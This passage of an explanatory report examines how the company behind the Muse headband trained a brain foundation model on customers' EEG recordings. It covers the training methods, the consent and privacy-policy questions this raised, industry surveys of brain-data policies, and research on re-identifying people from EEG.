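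Muse does not seem to encourage access to raw data. A participant in the discussion *Has anyone been able to export past meditation session history* recalled a notice in which the company withdrew support for public tools that gave access to it, because of the cost of technical support. The notice reportedly also promised an export feature for the Muse app. Outside developers have continued to make tools for accessing raw data.

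alanK asked whether eight hours of data would be too much for a phone. Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle, as the EEG takes up only about 44 megabytes in compact form. A plain text file would be several times larger and have about 7.4 million rows, far more than an ordinary spreadsheet can open. The user would also need other software to stage the sleep. Free programs exist, and Banville and colleagues name one as a possible substitute for the staging software they used. The good laboratory results for the Muse S, however, came from Interaxon's software and do not carry over to a substitute.

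The user also gives up the sleep score and the sounds that respond to brain activity. An outside app may send the recording to its own servers, so a program that works with the internet switched off offers the best assurance that the recording stays at home.

### A company that asks before collecting raw EEG

The American company Neurable makes EEG technology for headphones that measure how well the wearer is concentrating. Under its *Privacy Policy* (2024), Neurable collects raw EEG only from users who opt in. Its *Terms of Service* also include a clause headed "Separate consent", which suggests that accepting the terms does not by itself count as agreeing to the collection of health data.

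The comparison shows that a company can sell a brain-sensing product without taking every customer's raw recordings. Sleep staging is harder than computing a focus score, and Interaxon could argue that it needs full-night recordings to improve it. That would justify asking some users for their recordings, but it is a weaker reason to collect them from everyone by default, if that is what the app does.

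Neurable's opt-in covers raw EEG but not measures derived from it, such as focus levels, which the company can also collect. Neurable may remove identifying information from personal data and use or share the result for its own business purposes, though it promises not to try to re-identify anyone. It sets no fixed limit on how long it keeps personal data.

Users can delete their account in the app or by contacting Neurable. They can also ask the company to delete their personal data, but it may refuse if it needs the data for legal reasons or to provide the service. It may also de-identify data it no longer needs instead of deleting it. If Neurable is acquired, the data can pass to the buyer. The same is true at more than two-thirds of the 57 companies in the Science investigation, according to Tech Times UK.

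## How users' recordings trained a brain model

Interaxon had far more recordings than experts could label. For its sleep software, technologists labeled the sleep stages in 200 nights of recordings, or about 1,600 hours. The company's archive of over a billion minutes is about 10,000 times as large. The older method of training required labels, so Interaxon could use almost none of the archive.

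Even with more labelling, some labels would have been unreliable. *Uncovering the structure of clinical EEG signals with self-supervised learning* (Banville, Chehab and colleagues, 2020) points out that experts often disagree about the same signal. For some tasks, nobody can supply a reliable label. For example, a researcher who asks someone to meditate cannot be sure that they are doing it.

Self-supervised learning avoids the need for labels by training on a practice task whose answers are already in the data. For example, software can cut a photograph into pieces, shuffle them and train a neural network to restore the order. The original photograph supplies the right answer, and a network that does this well has probably learned something about what objects look like. Engineers can then reuse the network for another task, such as naming the objects. Self-supervised learning made unlabelled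 home recordings valuable, because Interaxon could now train on any night a customer had recorded.

### Hubert Banville's experiments

Hubert Banville was a doctoral student at Inria, the French national computing institute, and Université Paris-Saclay while working as a researcher at Interaxon. In the 2020 paper, his team tried three practice tasks on EEG. The simplest uses pairs of 30-second windows from the same night. The right answer is "near" if the two windows start close together in time and "far" if they start far apart. The software ignores pairs in between.

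The task works because a sleep stage usually lasts between 1 and 40 minutes, so two nearby windows probably come from the same stage. The network turns each window into a list of 100 numbers. A simple classifier then looks at the differences between the two lists and gives a score s, positive for "near" and negative for "far". The error for each pair is:

loss = log(1 + exp(−y × s))

Here y is 1 if the windows were near and −1 if they were far. A score of 2 gives a loss of about 0.13 for a near pair and about 2.13 for a far pair. To keep the loss low, the network has to produce similar numbers for windows from the same stage, although it isn't given the stages. The team drew 2,000 pairs from each of 595 training nights, which gave 1.19 million examples without any labelling.

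The other two tasks were to judge whether three windows were in the right order and to pick which of several windows came next. *Learning the Relative Composition of EEG Signals Using Pairwise Relative Shift Pretraining*, an Apple project, applies a similar idea to transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT, by training them to predict how far apart in time two windows are.

Banville's team tested what the network had learned by freezing it and training a simple classifier on its output, this time with labels. The best result was 72.3% across five sleep stages, where guessing would give 20%. With only one labelled window per stage, the self-supervised approach beat a conventionally trained network by up to 22.8 percentage points. The lead disappeared at around 10,000 labelled windows per stage, beyond which the conventional network was ahead by 1.6 to 3.5 points.

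Interaxon's own labelled nights were past that point. The 126 nights on which it trained its sleep staging contain roughly 115,000 windows, an average of about 23,000 per stage. If Banville's result carries over to Muse recordings, unlabelled data should help the company less with sleep staging than with questions that have few labelled examples, such as whether someone has a particular illness. However, the networks in this experiment were tiny by current standards, and a larger one might keep benefiting from unlabelled data even with more labelled examples.

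All of these experiments used public clinical data, not Muse recordings. The sleep data were 994 nights from the PhysioNet Challenge 2018, a competition dataset of people with suspected sleep apnoea. The rest were 2,993 hospital recordings from Temple University in Philadelphia, on which the best method told normal from abnormal EEG with 79.4% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. *Muse's Interpreting Brain Data Is Hard. Here’s How Machine Learning Could Help* credits datasets from Muse headbands with having "enabled the application of a new machine learning approach", which does not match the paper.

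The obvious next step was to use customers' recordings. In January 2021, *Interaxon's New Deep Learning Discovery Paves Way for AI Interpretation of Brainwave Data* announced that such methods would let scientists, including Interaxon's, "leverage, mine and utilize large amounts of unlabeled EEG data". The company then had 165 million minutes of meditation sessions. By March 2025, it was reporting over 1 billion minutes of brain data.

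Banville did use customers' overnight recordings in his next project. He, Wood and colleagues wanted to train a network to ignore an electrode when it loses contact with the skin. *Robust learning from corrupted EEG with dynamic spatial filtering* (2021) used 98 recordings from 67 Muse customers. A trained scorer labelled the recordings, and the team kept the 17 noisiest for testing and used the cleaner ones for training and tuning.

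The 2024 age study was much larger, with 4,191 meditation sessions as well as the 1,020 nights. When estimating age from a night of sleep, Banville and colleagues' model was typically wrong by 7.6 years, compared with 11.4 years for always guessing the group's median age. For consent, both papers rely on Muse's July 2020 privacy policy, which covered the use of EEG for scientific research. Interaxon's researchers were training models on customers' recordings by May 2021, more than five years before the Science report. Each of those models did one job and needed labels or known ages, whereas the FBM is a general model that the company uses in its products.

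### Training a transformer on EEG

Interaxon has released few details of how it trained the FBM. Most EEG transformers go through similar steps, though, and one common version works like this:

1. **Cut up the signal.** Software filters out electrical interference and divides the recording into windows, often of 30 seconds, and then into smaller pieces. Warner, Mago and colleagues, in *ZUNA*, an EEG model that the American company Zyphra released in 2026, use pieces of an eighth of a second. At the Muse's sampling rate, such a piece would hold 32 voltages per channel.
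2. **Turn each piece into a vector.** A vector is a list of numbers, here perhaps a hundred or so, that describes the shape of the wave in that piece. The software also records when the piece occurred and which electrode it came from.
3. **Hide some of the pieces.** The software removes them from the input but keeps them as the answers.
4. **Predict what is missing.** The transformer compares the remaining pieces with one another and calculates how much each should count towards the prediction. If half of a sleep spindle is missing, the visible half should count for a lot.
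5. **Measure the error.** The software compares the prediction with the hidden signal.
6. **Adjust the weights.** Weights are the numbers inside the network that determine its predictions. The software works out how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

The software repeats steps 3 to 6 many thousands of times with different recordings. A simple formula for the error in step 5 is the mean squared error:

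loss = (1/N) × Σ (predicted voltage − true voltage)²

N is the number of hidden voltages, and Σ means adding up the squared differences for all of them. Suppose the true voltages are 20, −10 and 5 µV and the model predicts 17, −6 and 5 µV. The differences are 3, 4 and 0, and their squares add up to 25, so the loss is 25/3, or about 8.3.

Engineers then fine-tune the model on overnight recordings that technologists have labelled with sleep stages. They add a final layer that outputs a sleep stage and adjust the weights again until the model's stages match the technologists'.

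After training, the model consists of weights and can run without the recordings. But each recording has slightly changed those weights, and the changes from thousands of people are mixed together, which is why Bradbury describes removing users' influence afterwards as extremely difficult.

Mean squared error has a weakness with EEG because slow waves are much larger than everything else. A model that predicts a 100 µV slow wave 10% too small makes the same squared error as one that entirely misses a 10 µV spindle of the same duration. A model can therefore get a low loss by fitting the large waves and ignoring small rhythms that matter. Banville's team had this problem in 2020, when a network they trained to reproduce its input did much worse than networks trained on the three practice tasks.

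*LEAD (2025)*, which describes an EEG model for detecting Alzheimer's disease, lists contrastive learning as the other main strategy besides predicting hidden pieces. Contrastive learning adjusts the network's weights until it produces similar vectors for pairs of windows that belong together and different vectors for pairs that do not. Banville's near-and-far task is related to this method.

### What Interaxon has disclosed about the FBM

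In June 2025, Muse described the FBM as a transformer trained on several types of sensor data and said engineers can fine-tune it for new uses. This description matches the general recipe but omits the practice task.

The most specific clue is a talk abstract on Microsoft's website. *Neural Representation Learning in the Wild*, by Abou Jaoude, Aimone and colleagues, describes using "participant-level contrastive learning" with transformers. The abstract does not name the FBM or define the phrase, but in this field it normally means that two windows count as a match if they come from the same person. The speakers work for Interaxon, and one of them co-founded it, so the FBM probably uses this method or a similar one.

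If so, the model was trained to recognise what stays the same in one person's brain signals and differs from everyone else's. This would be useful for personalised feedback, but it would also mean that telling people apart was part of the training task, even after the company had removed their names.

Interaxon's releases and the abstract do not give the number of weights, the length of the windows, the number of people whose recordings were used for training, or how the company chose them. They also do not report how well the model predicts recordings it has not seen.

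### How much data went into it

Interaxon and the press have published four figures about the data behind the FBM.

| Date | Source | Figure | In hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Muse, launch of Athena | "trained on over 80,000 sessions" | Not given |
| June 2025 | Muse, AI platform release | An archive of over 1 billion minutes from more than 16 million sessions "underpins" the model | 16.7 million |
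| October 2025 | Interaxon, *Sleep, by Design* | "trained on over 1 billion minutes of EEG" | 16.7 million |
| November 2026 | Science, through press coverage | About 50,000 hours of recordings used in training | 50,000 |

The totals of 50,000 hours and 80,000 sessions are consistent with a mix of meditation and sleep recordings. They give an average of 37.5 minutes per session. In the 2024 age study, the average meditation lasted about 14 minutes and the average night 7.6 hours. If about 95% of the training sessions were meditations and 5% were nights, they would average 37.5 minutes, and the nights would supply roughly two-thirds of the hours. This is only one possible mix, as Interaxon has not published the real one.

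The June figure is compatible with both, because a company can truthfully say that a large archive underpins a model even if it used only a small part of the archive to train the model. The 50,000 hours are 0.3% of the archive, and the 80,000 sessions are 0.5% of the 16 million.

The October claim conflicts with them, implying about 333 times as much training data as Science reported. Interaxon may have trained a new version on the whole archive by then, in which case Science's figure describes an older one. Or the October release may have mistakenly given the size of the archive as the size of the training set. The second explanation seems more likely. A March 2025 Muse release had already given 1 billion minutes as the total brain data collected and 80,000 sessions as the training data, and Science published its much smaller figure a year after the October release. Still, the four figures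 may not describe the same version of the model, and only Interaxon can confirm which explanation is right.

In *Large-Scale Foundation Models and AI Systems for Neuroscience*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) caution that the steady gains language models get from more data may not carry over to brain recordings, which vary a lot between people and over time. Training on a small, well-chosen part of the archive could therefore have been sensible.

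A user's chance of being in the training set depends heavily on which figure is right. If the October claim is right, nearly everyone who had uploaded a recording by then contributed to the model. If the company instead picked 80,000 sessions at random, each session had about a 1 in 200 chance of being included. Someone with ten sessions would have had about a 5% chance of having at least one included, and someone with 200 nights about 63%. A long-term user such as Jinnah could therefore easily be in the training set even if the smaller figure is right. The selection was probably not random, though. For the 2024 study, Banville and colleagues picked recordings with excellent signal quality and an even spread of ages, and Interaxon may have used similar criteria for the FBM.

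### What the model is used for

Interaxon presents the FBM as the basis of its newest features. In March 2025 it said the model personalised the training exercises in Athena. In October it added AI Coach, Deep Sleep Stimulation, Smart Alarm and Smart Nap to the list. In the June release, Interaxon mentions "translation layers" that connect the FBM to generative AI, which is presumably how AI Coach turns brain signals into sentences.

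Not everyone who supplied the data got these features. By the time Athena went on sale in March 2025, Interaxon had already trained the model on 80,000 sessions, so those sessions must have come almost entirely from older headbands. Under the October schedule, AI Coach was for the Muse 2 and Athena, and the other three features were for Athena only. Someone who had slept in an original Muse S or a Gen 2 for years could have helped train the model and received none of the four features.

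There is little published evidence that the FBM works well. In June 2025 Muse announced that its sleep staging was as accurate as expert scorers, but gave no figures. The Ottawa laboratory study later found good agreement between the sleep stages assigned by Interaxon's software and those assigned by a technologist, but this comparison could not show how much training on unlabelled recordings had contributed. To measure that, the company would have to train the same network with and without those recordings and compare the results.

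Other researchers have made this comparison with their own models. In *Sleep EEG foundation models reveal within-stage microstructure that improves health screening*, transformers pretrained on 11,261 unlabelled nights of recordings outperformed identical ones trained from scratch. At eight hours a night, that is about 90,000 hours, the same order of magnitude as the 50,000 hours in the Science report. The pretrained transformers were also better than models trained first on sleep stages at estimating body mass index, age, mood and cognition, but only about equal for sex and the severity of apnoea. This makes it plausible that the FBM learned more than sleep stages from its training data, including things that users never set out to measure. The evidence is indirect, because these were different models and the recordings came from sleep laboratories.

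Interaxon's medical claims go further. The uses listed in its June release include grouping people by brain patterns that may reflect "cognitive resilience or early decline" and detecting anomalies that may indicate "emerging neurological issues". Testing either claim would require people with known diagnoses, or a group that researchers follow until some become ill. Ordinary Muse recordings do not include this health information, so in the age study Banville and colleagues could not check whether people whose brains looked old for their age were in worse health.

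Muse also said that the FBM would speed up work on cognitive decline and mental health "without costly new datasets". Self-supervised learning reduces the number of labelled examples needed for training, but a company still needs labelled cases to check whether the finished model is right. Yang and colleagues find the same gap in testing across the field. For example, reports of models that predict seizures often use old recordings from a single hospital.

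Interaxon's June list of uses does not include detecting seizures, and Tech Times UK notes that the investigation did not show that the FBM can detect them.

### Comparison with an openly documented model

*BrainCodes* (Avramidis, Tashev and Emmanouilidou, 2026) describes a small EEG foundation model that Avramidis developed during an internship at Microsoft Research. The paper appeared in October 2026, a month before the Science report. It gives most of the details that Interaxon has left out, and two of its tests use Muse recordings.

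| | BrainCodes | FBM |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | About 820 hours from 1,131 children and adolescents | About 50,000 hours according to Science, over 1 billion minutes according to Interaxon |
| Source | Research recordings with 128 channels | Muse users' recordings |
| Practice task | Predict hidden pieces, and detect artificial bursts | Not stated, probably contrastive learning |
| Trainable weights | 1.9 million | Not stated |
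| Published tests | 14 datasets, with scores | None that isolate the model |

BrainCodes avoids the problem with mean squared error by predicting codes instead of voltages. A separate network first replaces each short piece of signal with codes from a fixed list of 256, and the transformer then predicts the missing codes. A wrong code counts as an error whether the wave is large or small, so large waves no longer dominate the loss. BrainCodes also adds short artificial rhythms to some recordings and trains the model to report their frequency, duration and location, which encourages it to detect real rhythms such as spindles.

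The FBM used about 61 times as many hours of recordings as BrainCodes, but only about twice as many channel-hours (hours multiplied by the number of channels). Its 50,000 hours of four-channel Muse recordings make 200,000 channel-hours, while the 128-channel BrainCodes data makes about 105,000. ZUNA used about 2 million channel-hours of public EEG, ten times the Muse total. Channel-hours are a rough measure because neighbouring electrodes pick up much the same signal, so 128 channels hold far less than 32 times the information of four. The Muse recordings also probably cover more varied conditions, since people made them at home.

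BrainCodes outperformed the comparison models on average across the 14 tests. When the researchers cut the number of electrodes to four, it kept 91% of its performance. This weakens the argument that a company must train on its customers' recordings to build a general model for a four-electrode headband.

The tests on real Muse recordings were too small to refute the argument. One covered movement in 19 people, the other covered mental states in four, and neither involved sleep. The only test of sleep staging on a consumer-style device used in-ear electrodes on ten people. Interaxon could reasonably reply that a model for people sleeping at home needs recordings made there, with their noise and lost electrode contact. It could support that reply by running the FBM on the same Muse tests and publishing the scores, without releasing any customer's recording.

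## How users learned what their recordings were used for

Interaxon began praising its brain model (FBM) in press releases in March 2025, but its privacy policy did not mention AI training until *Science* asked about it. For about the first 20 months of this promotion, most customers had no practical way of learning that their recordings had trained the model.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | A version of Muse's privacy policy covers the use of EEG for scientific research |
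| January 2021 | Interaxon publicises a method for training AI on unlabelled EEG |
| March to October 2025 | Three press releases promote the FBM and the data behind it |
| By 8 November 2026 | Science questions Interaxon, Interaxon changes its policy, and the Science report appears |
| 9 to 13 November 2026 | Technology and security sites retell the report |

The press coverage does not give dates for the magazine's questions or the policy change. The policy had changed by 8 November, when a social media post reproduced by Tech Times UK mentioned the change.

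### The privacy policy before and after

The best record of Interaxon's older policy is *Safeguarding Brain Data*, a review of 30 companies that Genser, Damianos and Yuste wrote for the Neurorights Foundation. They began contacting the companies in August 2023 and published the review in April 2024. Interaxon may have revised the policy between then and the Science investigation, but the version they quote is probably close to the one in force when it trained the first FBM, which it had finished by March 2025.

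That version listed the data the headband collects, including brainwave patterns from EEG, heartbeat patterns, movement and temperature. It also described a voluntary research programme. People who joined agreed to let Interaxon share their data, including EEG but not their names, with third parties for research into the brain and body and to improve products and services.

Under the clause most relevant to everyone else, Interaxon would delete a customer's personal information when they deleted their account or withdrew consent, but it "may continue to use de-identified data and aggregate information" from their use of the products. If nobody logged into an account, Interaxon could keep its personal information for up to ten years before deleting it.

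The new wording is available only in paraphrase. According to Bradbury, the policy now states that Interaxon uses de-identified data to train machine learning models. Tech Times UK reports that the company *could* use the data this way, which would tell customers only that Interaxon reserves the right to do so.

### Interaxon's response

Tom's Hardware quotes Nadia Kumentas, Interaxon's chief marketing officer, as replying, "We agree users should be explicitly informed." Tech Times UK presents this as an admission that the company should have told customers earlier. In the quoted statement, which is narrower, Kumentas accepts the principle but does not say whether Interaxon believes it broke a promise to anyone.

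Interaxon did not dispute the main finding. *同意看睡眠報告不等於授權腦波 穿戴裝置蒐集數千萬小時隱私訓練AI* (許, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site DQ, reports that the company acknowledged training AI on about 50,000 hours of recordings. This was a substantial concession, and it makes the figure more reliable than the magazine's estimate alone would.

Interaxon also stressed that it had removed names and email addresses before training, and Bradbury credits it for this. The next section covers how much this protects users. But even perfect anonymity would not settle the complaint about notice, because a customer can still object to helping build a commercial model with an untraceable recording.

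### Whether a press release counts as notice

The press releases are good evidence that the company was not hiding the model. Interaxon had publicised its work on AI and brainwave data since January 2021, and Muse promoted the dataset behind the FBM in a June 2025 release.

The June release did reach some outsiders. Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models*, where they name Muse as a company that has begun putting such models into headbands. They study the ethics of this technology at Duke University, so they had a professional reason to find the release.

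Someone who already owned an older Muse would not normally read the launch announcement for a new headband. Privacy policies rest on what Genser and colleagues call notice and consent, in which a company tells people what it will do with their data and then asks them to agree. Interaxon had already trained the AI model by the time of the March 2025 release, so the announcement came too late to give users the chance to refuse.

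Even a customer who read the June release might reasonably have assumed that the recordings came from people who had joined the voluntary research programme that Muse's policy had described. The size of the dataset suggested otherwise, but customers should not have to work out from a marketing figure whether a company is using their brain recordings.

Interaxon could reply that hardly anyone reads privacy policies either. Genser and colleagues accept that people struggle with them even when they first see them, and think it unrealistic to expect anyone to keep checking for changes. If they are right, adding a sentence to the policy may not change what most customers know.

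A policy, unlike a press release, is something that customers accept as part of using the product and that a journalist or regulator can compare with what the company does. This story came from such a comparison. Even so, the objection shows that the policy change falls short of the standard Kumentas endorsed. To inform users explicitly, Interaxon would need to put the information where they will see it, such as in a question in the app before the first recording.

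Other companies say they ask users to opt in. Neurable, for example, advertises its opt-in as informed, time-limited and openly requested, and promises not to remove functions without the user's consent. An opt-in from Interaxon would mean little without a similar promise, because customers who lost their sleep reports by refusing would have little real choice.

### What users had agreed to

許 cites unnamed experts who say that agreeing to a sleep report is not the same as giving a company the recording for AI training. Their argument is sound, because the app can stage a night's sleep with that night's recording and a finished model, without adding the recording to the next model's training data.

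Every sleep report depends on software trained on earlier sleepers' recordings. One possible defence of using new users' recordings is therefore that they should contribute in turn. This is a good reason to ask for their recordings, but it does not show that they have agreed. Any obligation is also weaker than it might seem, because Interaxon trained its original sleep-staging software on only 126 labelled nights.

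#### Research

The studies by Banville and colleagues, which relied on Muse's July 2020 policy, fit the ordinary meaning of "research" because the team asked a question and published the method and results for others to check. The FBM also involved research, but Interaxon has published little about it and sells products built on it. A customer who agreed to "research" would probably picture work like the Banville studies.

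People who joined the later research programme gave broader consent, which covered improving products as well as understanding the brain, so Interaxon has a reasonable case for using their recordings. Their consent still doesn't clearly cover training the FBM, because the clause that Genser and colleagues quote concerns sharing data with third parties, and Interaxon trained the FBM for itself.

The programme invited some customers to contribute their recordings to research, so the others could reasonably conclude that theirs would not be used. It would help to know how many of the 50,000 hours came from participants. It seems unlikely that all of them did, because Interaxon would then have had a much better answer for *Science* than the one Kumentas gave.

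#### Product improvement

Companies often reserve the right to use customers' data to improve their products. Narbis, a maker of EEG glasses whose policy closely resembles Muse's in several places, told customers that it used de-identified information for this purpose. Interaxon, which makes Muse, may well have had a similar clause. Because the FBM powers features of the headband, a literal reading of "product improvement" could cover training it.

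A general model has uses beyond the product that supplied the data. Hanley and colleagues describe brain foundation models as a new situation because developers repurpose recordings on a large scale, combine data from different settings and leave the applications open. They cite BrainWave, a model that needed only five labelled examples to learn to detect early-stage Alzheimer's disease. A customer who agreed to help improve a sleep tracker could not easily have predicted that the same recording might contribute to a dementia test.

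Genser and colleagues had raised a similar concern in 2024, warning that a company could use different software to diagnose brain disease from recordings made to measure attention. The company would still have to run the new software on the old recordings. Once a foundation model has been trained on recordings, however, engineers can adapt the model to a new purpose without opening the recordings again.

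A reasonable test is whether customers could have predicted the use from the terms they accepted. Using recordings to improve the detection of deep sleep would pass, but using them to train a general model that the company hopes to turn into a diagnostic platform probably would not, unless the terms said so.

A company could tell customers that it wants to train a model for many purposes, some of them medical and some not yet known, and let them decide. Some people would agree, particularly if the company promised to tell them about new uses. This answers an objection Interaxon could raise, that the test would make general models impossible to build because nobody can list every future use.

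Hanley and colleagues would go further than improving consent forms. They argue that brain data carries stronger expectations of protection than text or images because it comes from the body and because hospitals and research institutions have traditionally governed it tightly. They suggest shifting the debate from ownership and copyright, which dominate arguments about language models, to stewardship, dignity and collective governance. For a headband company, this would presumably mean some continuing oversight of what the model does, as well as asking users for consent at the start.

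The argument about expectations is weaker for Muse users than for hospital patients, because buying a wellness gadget has never come with a hospital's protections. But Interaxon has encouraged such expectations by advertising "clinical-grade" readings.

#### De-identified data

Interaxon's best argument from the policy's text is the clause on de-identified data. The clause allowed the company to continue using such data, and the wording quoted by Genser and colleagues set no limit on the purpose. A lawyer could argue that training a model counts as using data.

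However, the clause described what would happen after someone closed their account, so it would be an odd main explanation for what Interaxon did with active customers' recordings. This explanation also depends on whether a recording without a name counts as de-identified, and companies disagreed about that. Emotiv, a San Francisco maker of EEG headsets, told its customers that EEG on its own could not identify them, while Healium, which sells meditation products that use EEG, told its customers that it could.

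### Recordings made before the policy changed

Tech Times UK points out that Interaxon had already used the 50,000 hours of recordings when it changed the policy's wording. The new policy can inform people who make recordings now, but the people whose recordings were already used had no choice and can only find out afterwards.

Some companies treat continued use as agreement to a changed policy. The Emotiv policy that Genser and colleagues reviewed had such a clause. If Interaxon has one too, a long-term user such as Jinnah could accept the new terms just by wearing the headband to bed. That agreement would be weak, and it could reasonably apply only to what the company does from then on. Someone who stopped using their Muse in 2023 does nothing that could count as agreement, yet Interaxon may still hold their recordings.

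The company has already trained a model on these older recordings, but it can still decide whether to use them again. It could train the next version only on recordings from people who have received clear notice, or ask the owners of older recordings for permission.

A shortage of data is a poor reason not to ask users for permission. Asking would shrink the available data, since many former users would never reply, but Interaxon has claimed an archive of about 16.7 million hours. If people who agreed accounted for 1% of it, the company would have about 167,000 hours, more than three times the amount in the Science report. However, the people who agreed might differ from other users in ways that made the model less general.

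According to 許, Emotiv had trained what it calls a Large Brain model on recordings from users of its higher-end devices. After the investigation, it reportedly changed its terms to require users to opt in before it trains on their de-identified neural data. Its privacy policy had already listed transparency as a guiding principle, defined there as telling people what it collects and how it will process the data. The change suggests that Emotiv thinks it can develop a brain model with users' permission. According to press reports, Interaxon now tells users about the training but does not offer them a similar choice.

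Users also need to be told when a policy changes. Under Muse's older policy, Interaxon would post a revised version and might also email customers, depending on the circumstances. NextSense, which makes EEG earbuds, makes a firmer commitment in *How we keep your data safe* (2025), promising to notify users through its app of material changes, including changes in how it uses data. Genser and colleagues recommend notifying users before a change takes effect, so that anyone who objects can stop using the product first. It is unclear whether Interaxon contacted its customers about the 2026 change or left them to learn of it from the news.

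### The survey of 57 companies and the 2024 review

Interaxon's policy was not unusually bad for the industry. The Science reporters examined 57 companies that collect brain data, and many gave customers less information than Interaxon did. Genser and colleagues had asked some of the same questions two years earlier.

| | Science, 57 companies (2026) | Genser and colleagues, 30 companies (2024) |
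|---|---|---|
| States that it will not sell the data | 6 (11%) | 4 (13%) |
| Allows transfer to a new owner | More than two-thirds | 12 (40%) |
| Has a policy only for website visitors | 11 (19%) | 8 (27%) |
| Has no policy | 4 (7%) | 0 |

The last two rows together cover companies that published no policy for the device itself, which made up 26% of the Science survey and 27% of the 2024 review. Their customers could find out about website cookies at best, but not about brain recordings. The two figures are close, so the problem seems to be a lasting feature of the industry, though the samples may differ.

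The share of companies that allow a transfer appears to have risen sharply. Some companies may have added such clauses, but the two surveys may also have counted different things. The press coverage does not explain how the reporters chose the 57 companies or interpreted their policies. Muse was already among the 12 companies in 2024, when its policy allowed Interaxon to transfer personal information as an asset in a merger or sale, including during insolvency. 許's article reproduces a social media post claiming that Interaxon told *Science* that brain data is "the most valuable part of the company". If the post is accurate, a buyer would probably want the recordings at least as much as the headbands.

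Six companies promised not to sell brain data, but the other 51 do not necessarily sell it. In the 2024 review, two companies implied that they sold data, four ruled it out and 24 did not mention the subject. Genser and colleagues conclude that more than 85% of the companies could apparently sell customers' data under certain circumstances. This shows how little the companies had promised, but it is not evidence of sales.

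Their method was otherwise careful. They searched for companies that sold brain-recording devices directly to consumers, excluding medical devices and products sold only to businesses. Two researchers separately coded each policy document, for example by marking whether it allowed customers to delete their data, and consulted a third when they disagreed. The team also asked each company up to three times for further documents. Eleven replied, and none supplied an additional policy.

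The review covers what companies published, not how they behaved. Its authors are not neutral, since Yuste chairs the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for legal protection of brain data, and Genser is the foundation's outside lawyer. The counts are still useful because the review quotes the policies at length, so readers can check many of its judgements.

It found that 29 of the 30 companies appeared to have access to customers' neural data without meaningful limits. The exception was the Austrian company g.tec, whose Unicorn headset sends the recording to the customer's own computer. FocusCalm, a headband for concentration training, also kept less data than most. According to its policy, the app kept EEG on the customer's device and deleted it after each use.

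Muse was one of only 13 companies whose policies explicitly mentioned neural data, and it explained that customers could withdraw consent. But it was not among the ten companies that committed to telling customers about a new policy in a way likely to reach them. Its policy said only that it "may" do so.

In their review, Genser and colleagues asked whether companies collected, kept, shared, sold and protected neural data, but not whether they trained AI models on it. Muse could therefore look better than average in 2024 even though its policy did not mention AI training, the use that *Science* reported two years later.

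## Whether removing names makes the recordings anonymous

Interaxon removed users' names and email addresses before it trained its brain model. A recording without these direct identifiers is harder to trace to a person, but it is anonymous only if nobody could trace it by other practical means. *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues, 2026) describes a halfway state called pseudonymisation, in which a code replaces the name and someone separately keeps the key that links them.

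Even without names, Interaxon's research database of Muse users held details such as age, region and session dates. Banville and colleagues evidently thought some of these details could identify people. When they published a chart of individual users' sessions, they showed only 50 sessions per person and shifted the dates by random amounts.

### Tracing a recording without analysing the brain waves

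In a linkage attack, someone matches details in a dataset, such as age and postcode, against a source that includes names, such as an electoral roll. According to research cited by Pernet and colleagues, such attacks are highly likely to succeed when the details include location.

Session times could also identify a sleep headband's user. Suppose everyone's bedtimes are spread evenly over a single hour and the database stores them to the minute. Four nights then allow 60⁴, or about 13 million, combinations of start times, far more than the 500,000 members Interaxon reports. Anyone with a named log of the same four nights, such as one from a phone's health app, could probably pick out the matching user. It is unclear whether the copies used for training kept session times.

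An unfiltered recording also contains a clue to the sleeper's location. Mains electricity hums at 60 Hz in North America and 50 Hz in Europe, so a recording that Jinnah made in Leicester would probably contain a 50 Hz hum. This clue is weak by itself, but combined with age and sex, it narrows down who the sleeper could be.

### How EEG can identify someone

Identifying a person from their brain waves takes four steps:

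1. **Extract features.** Software reduces the nameless recording to numbers that differ between people but stay fairly stable in one person.
2. **Find known recordings.** The attacker extracts the same features from recordings whose owners they know.
3. **Compare.** Software calculates how far apart the two sets of numbers are.
4. **Choose.** The closest known recording gives the most likely name.

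A simple measure for step 3 is the straight-line distance:

distance = √ Σ (feature in nameless recording − feature in known recording)²

Suppose the software compares two features: the frequency of the alpha rhythm, in hertz, and how steeply power falls at higher frequencies. The values are 10.2 and 1.4 for the nameless recording, 10.1 and 1.5 for Anna's, and 9.0 and 1.2 for Ben's. The nameless recording is at a distance of about 0.14 from Anna's and 1.22 from Ben's, so the software matches it to Anna. Real systems use many more features and put them on a common scale.

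The steepness in this example is a real feature. Demuru and Fraschini (2020), in *EEG fingerprinting*, found that the background part of the power spectrum, which remains after removing rhythms such as alpha, could identify people very accurately. Blinks and muscle activity also differ between people, according to Pernet and colleagues, so their traces in a headband recording can help an attacker identify the wearer.

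Step 2 is the main obstacle for an outsider. Pernet and colleagues point out that there is no database of "brain-prints" like the fingerprint databases police can search. An attacker would need another recording of the same person, perhaps from a clinic, a research study or a different EEG app.

Interaxon has no such difficulty with customers who still use their headbands, because the app uploads new recordings under their accounts. The company could compare these with older recordings that have had the names removed. There is no evidence that it has done so, but removing names protects users much less from the company or a future owner than from a stranger.

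### Identification experiments

Tech Times UK cites a Korea University study, *Individual identification based on resting-state EEG*, in which Choi, Choi and Hwang (2018) recorded 17 people as they repeatedly opened and closed their eyes. Their alpha rhythms grew in patterns across electrodes and frequencies that differed between people.

Later experiments used larger groups, sleep recordings and separate sessions. *CNN-Based Personal Identification System Using Resting State Electroencephalography* (Fan, Shi and Li, 2021) identified people from only half a second of waking EEG. *Disentangling EEG Fingerprinting and Sleep Biomarkers Using Generalized Weighted Ordinal Patterns* (Duarte, Arlenghi and colleagues, 2026) and *Bridging Privacy and Utility* (Fuhrmeister, Pelzer and colleagues, 2025) used sleep recordings with few channels. *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage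 in Motor-Imagery EEG* (Muhaimin and Nagarajan, 2026) identified people in a later session while they imagined moving their hands.

| Study | State | Channels | People | Separate sessions? | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Awake | Not stated | 17 | Apparently not | 88.4% | 5.9% |
| Fan and colleagues | Awake | 14 | 109 | Apparently not | 99.3% | 0.9% |
| Duarte and colleagues | Asleep | 1 | 31 | No | 63.9% | 3.2% |
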